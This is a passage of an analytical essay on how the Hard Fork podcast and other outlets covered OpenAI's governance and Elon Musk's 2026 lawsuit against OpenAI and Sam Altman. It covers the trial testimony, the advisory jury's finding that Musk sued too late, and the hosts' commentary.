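Roose then asked why any of this mattered. He raised the argument, without saying he believed it, that perhaps reporters should study the models instead, because an honest executive could still release a catastrophic system and a manipulative one could release a safe one. The guests replied that OpenAI's founders had believed the opposite and had set up a nonprofit partly because they feared an "AGI dictatorship," in which whoever built AGI first would hold enormous power. But the guests conceded much of the argument. They were most worried about the lack of "structures around these individuals," and they did not want Musk or anyone else in Altman's place.

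A host brought up a former colleague's remark that Altman builds elaborate guardrails for himself and then gets around them. In a good example from the article, Altman once agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if both of them asked him to. The board was alarmed when it later learned of this, because he had in effect picked his own private board. Altman disputes that description, and Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic." The host saw the same pattern in a new report by The Information that Altman had kept his finance chief, Sarah Friar, out of some key meetings. The host drew that conclusion quickly from a single news story, and there are more ordinary reasons to leave someone out of a meeting.

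By the end of the episode, hosts and guests broadly agreed that no one should have to rely on one executive's honesty, and they proposed regulation as the remedy. Earlier, while discussing Anthropic's newest model, a host had said it was "crazy" that companies could develop such systems with almost no rules. Nobody discussed the structure OpenAI had adopted less than six months before, or whether the Foundation and its safety committee would use their powers. Farrow told WNYC Studios that OpenAI is "functionally" a for-profit and that the nonprofit has a minority stake. The article also mentions that the two boards overlap, which is better evidence for his view than the size of the stake.

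### Nadella on the weekend Altman was out

The best illustration of how little a formal power may be worth came during Nadella's appearance at the hosts' second live show in June 2026. In the transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), a host describes how Microsoft spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal ordering laptops and opening a San Francisco office for OpenAI staff who were ready to leave. The nonprofit's board had the right to fire Altman, but it could not stop employees from following him to a company with the money to hire them all, and the 2025 agreements with the states did not change that.

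The host asked whether Microsoft would have been better off if Altman and Brockman had joined it. Nadella said he was "thrilled" that they had gone back to OpenAI, and that he mainly remembered the weekend for India losing to Australia at cricket. He described the OpenAI that Microsoft first backed as a nonprofit research lab with a for-profit unit. Asked what Microsoft had gained from a recent renegotiation, he listed its shareholding, OpenAI's business as a large customer, and its continuing rights to OpenAI's technology. The hosts did not ask whether the nonprofit still had any control over the company.

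Nadella's answer is good evidence of what Microsoft's chief executive was willing to say publicly about OpenAI that June, and Altman's account of their friendly phone call is good evidence of what Altman was willing to say the June before. Neither man was under oath or had to explain what he had asked for in private.

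## The 2026 trial: the hosts' commentary and the court record

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026, less than three weeks after Farrow and Marantz appeared on the show. For three weeks Musk, Altman, Brockman and others answered questions under oath, and lawyers confronted them with old emails and texts. On May 18 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Newton commented on the case at least twice before the verdict, once with a forecast and once with a joke, and readers can check both against the court record.

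### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

The court tried two main claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, alleged that OpenAI had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. Musk had donated roughly $38 million. The second, unjust enrichment, alleged that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit. The Ringer (2026) reported at the start of the trial that Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly aiding and abetting the change.

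Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, award $150 billion in damages and return OpenAI fully to nonprofit status, according to Fortune (2026). *I was a fool* (Weeks, 2026) puts the damages claim at $134 billion. Either figure is more than 3,500 times what Musk gave. A claim that large makes sense only because unjust enrichment is measured by what the defendant gained, and Musk valued the company built on his donations at $800 billion. The return to nonprofit status mattered most for the founding mission, since it would have undone a restructuring that two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose.

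Judges traditionally decide claims of this kind without a jury. Gonzalez Rogers used a nine-person advisory jury, whose verdict she could adopt or reject, and split the trial into liability and remedies phases.

### Testimony about the mission and control

Musk presented himself as a donor whom OpenAI had deceived. "I actually was a fool," he testified, according to Weeks, because he had provided "essentially free funding" for what became a for-profit company. Mike Isaac, who covered the trial for the Times, described Musk's broader argument on *The Daily*, the paper's news podcast. According to StationLM's notes on that episode, Musk warned that no charity would ever be safe if OpenAI got away with this. On CNBC, he had compared OpenAI to a group that people fund to save the Amazon rainforest, but that becomes a lumber company and sells the trees. The Wall Street Journal's podcast *The Journal*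 repeated the comparison.

The rainforest comparison assumes the point in dispute. A lumber company destroys what the donors wanted to save, but OpenAI's mission always included building AGI, and its leaders say they needed investors' money to do it. Musk had to show that he donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. According to StationLM's notes on *The Journal*, OpenAI's lawyer replied that "the only person who claims to have heard these promises is Mr. Musk himself." Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported seeing no smoking-gun document, text message or contract after two weeks of testimony.

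Brockman testified that "solving for the mission has always been my primary motivation." Any defendant in his position would say that, so emails written before the lawsuit are better evidence. Some of the most useful came from Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk and the mother of four of his children. In September 2017 she wrote to Jared Birchall, another Musk aide, about the negotiations over OpenAI's future. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live from the trial for The Verge, the sticking point was that Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk, or anyone, to have control. Zilis wrote that she and Birchall could call this stupid, but the founders were "holding firm on it." In other emails, she pressed for OpenAI to move into Tesla, which would solve its funding problem and let it work in secret.

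OpenAI had said in 2024 that Musk wanted "absolute control," but it chose the supporting documents from its own files. Zilis's emails make OpenAI's account of 2017 considerably more believable, because she was on Musk's side of the negotiation and had no reason to make Brockman and Sutskever look principled. But the founders' position in 2017 is awkward for the company. If they thought no single person should control AGI, it is fair to ask how well that standard is met by a board that includes Altman and whose members mostly also sit on the company's board.

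Altman gave the court another reason for refusing Musk. According to Weeks, Altman testified that Musk had talked of passing control of OpenAI to his children. Altman is Musk's opponent in the case, so his testimony deserves less weight than the emails, although it is consistent with them.

Mira Murati's testimony was more damaging to Altman. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, the former chief technology officer said Altman had told her that GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did not need a pre-release review by the deployment safety board. The New Yorker investigation had already described Microsoft releasing an early ChatGPT in India before a required review. Murati, who held a senior post at the time, added a sworn account about a different model. Her testimony bears directly on whether OpenAI developed AI safely, but much less on Musk's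 claims, since a skipped review would not prove that anyone had misused his donations.

Much of the questioning concerned character. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I think so. I would like to believe so." In the notes on *The Journal*, the question was whether Altman was "completely trustworthy." The difference matters a little, because few honest people would call themselves completely trustworthy without hesitating. Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial, like many, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe."

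On April 30, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to evidence about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). The judge paused the trial to question them about the bid. It was risky for Musk because jurors could see the lawsuit as another attempt by a competitor to get hold of OpenAI.

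Gruber (2026) published an account of the closing arguments on the blog Daring Fireball. According to it, Musk's side showed that the jury had heard from many liars but offered little evidence for the legal claims. OpenAI's defense depended on dates, and its lawyers' approaches suited that. Sarah Eddy simply put the company's evidence in chronological order. William Savitt counted the times Musk "didn't recall" something important, and asked how a sophisticated businessman could have failed to read a four-page term sheet OpenAI had sent him.

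### How the jury reached its verdict

OpenAI had argued since its opening statement that Musk had sued too late, whatever the merits of his case. A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed period to sue, which generally starts when the plaintiff knows, or should know, the facts behind the claim. The jurors considered this question first because finding that Musk was too late would end the case.

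The jurors had to decide when Musk learned of OpenAI's for-profit pivot. After about two hours, they found that he had known since at least 2021, which made all his claims too late, including the one against Microsoft. He had filed the federal suit in August 2024. Isaac's account on *The Daily* includes a message that Musk sent Altman after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, complaining of a "bait and switch." If Musk had first understood the change around then, he had waited less than two years to sue.

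The jury was advisory, so its finding had no force until Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, which she did the same day. After that, the court did not have to decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust (a question she had left open in March 2025), whether OpenAI had breached such a trust, or what remedies to order.

The jury found that Musk knew about the change by 2021 and so had sued too late. That finding does not establish whether the change was proper or a serious breach. Weeks correctly attributes the verdict to timing, but later describes the founders' long fight over who should control AGI and writes that the jury "said it shouldn't be Elon," although the jury did not address that question.

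The date also limits what the verdict can settle about the restructuring. By 2021 Musk could have known about the capped-profit company, created in 2019, but not that OpenAI would remove the profit caps in October 2025, more than a year after he sued. The finding is therefore easiest to understand as a judgment that he waited too long to challenge the 2019 structure, and it does not show that a court has approved the new one.

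The commentators who doubted Musk's case in 2024 were right that he would lose, but he lost mostly for reasons other than the ones they gave. Thompson expected him to lose because he had no contract, and Quinn thought he was the wrong person to bring the suit. The court did not need to adopt either view. Quinn's point about state officials still holds, because Musk's delay does not count against the attorneys general. They can still enforce the commitments they obtained in 2025, but they are unlikely to ask a court to undo the new structure because they agreed not to object to it.

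Musk said he would appeal. Newton's newsletter, Platformer, reported this in *Following* with the line "the judge vows to throw that case out, too." The line is imprecise because a trial judge does not decide an appeal, although she could reject any request for a new trial and would probably get the case back if a higher court revived it. Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, such as when Musk knew. He would have more room to argue about the law, for example how much a donor must know before the time limit for suing starts to run. A successful appeal on the deadline would most likely send the unanswered questions back to the trial court, and would not by itself establish that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

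### Newton's forecast and the show's coverage

In the trial's first days, according to notes in StationLM's *Casey Newton* profile, Newton said the outcome would depend less on legal merit than on whether jurors believed the harm to Musk was real or strategic. The notes are machine summaries of other people's podcasts from April 29. Eight shows have almost the same entry, so they probably repeat one recording and should count as a single second-hand report.

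The forecast was partly right. The jury reached its verdict without considering the merits, but it also didn't need to decide whether Musk's injury was real. A donor with a real grievance and pure motives would also have lost if he had waited as long. The judge's broader remark about whom to believe proved more accurate, because jurors had to decide whether to believe Musk about when he understood the change. OpenAI's lawyers had told the jury the day before that Musk had sued too late, so Newton could have accounted for the deadline. He may have done so in a passage that the summaries omitted.

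In emphasizing Musk's motives, he also returned to a question the hosts had asked in March 2024 about who stood to gain from the suit. At trial, the bid and Zilis's emails provided plenty of evidence on that question.

The joke is better documented, since Weeks quotes Newton on *Hard Fork* calling the trial "a way to smuggle a bunch of gossip into the public record." Weeks does not name the episode, but the article appeared on a Tuesday, the day after the verdict, and the show normally came out on Fridays. Newton therefore almost certainly said it by May 15, before the verdict. StationLM lists the May 8 episode's topics as prediction markets, a journalist's year of AI experiments and a school for attention, so the most likely sources are "OpenAI's Big Reset," from around May 1, and the May 15 episode.

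The joke was a fair description of the coverage. The Ringer (2026), in an article on Altman's defense, named his texts with Murati during his 2023 dismissal as the trial's most viral exhibit. He asked her whether things looked "directionally good or bad," and she answered, "Directionally very bad." The account on Gruber's blog called gossip the real point of the trial. But the joke understates how much the public record gained. The process that released the texts also produced Murati's testimony about safety review and the emails about who should control OpenAI. Reporters had spent years trying to establish such things from anonymous sources.

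Both remarks are Newton's, so they are no guide to what Roose thought.

Hard Fork's episode descriptions suggest that the case was a minor subject on the show by mid-May. *A.I. Safety Is So Back*, released the day after closing arguments, led with the Trump administration's change of tone on AI safety, and its reading list included a report that the White House might vet models before release. That choice fits the interest in regulation that the hosts showed in their April conversation with Farrow and Marantz. The trial could easily have come up in the episode's closing round of the week's wildest headlines.

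On May 22, four days after the verdict, Hard Fork led with Google's developer conference and an interview with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The episode notes list a Times article, "Elon Musk Loses $150 Billion Suit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman," as further reading, probably for the closing news roundup, System Update. Platformer's headline was "Elon loses the OpenAI trial." Both headlines are accurate but omit the reason Musk lost, so they don't show whether the hosts told their audience that OpenAI had won on timing alone. Isaac did tell listeners of *The Daily* that the jury thought Musk had known by 2021.

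The verdict provisionally answered the hosts' 2024 question about the suit's "impact on the company." OpenAI kept its executives and its new structure, and within days there was talk it would soon go public, according to KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026). At their live show in June, one of the hosts joked that OpenAI's filing for a stock-market listing wasn't available yet but ChatGPT could make one up.

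Nadella was the hosts' first guest at the live show, less than a month after the jury's finding ended Musk's claim against Microsoft. StationLM's *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 1* (2026) shows the hosts moving from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI to Microsoft's own models without asking about the trial.
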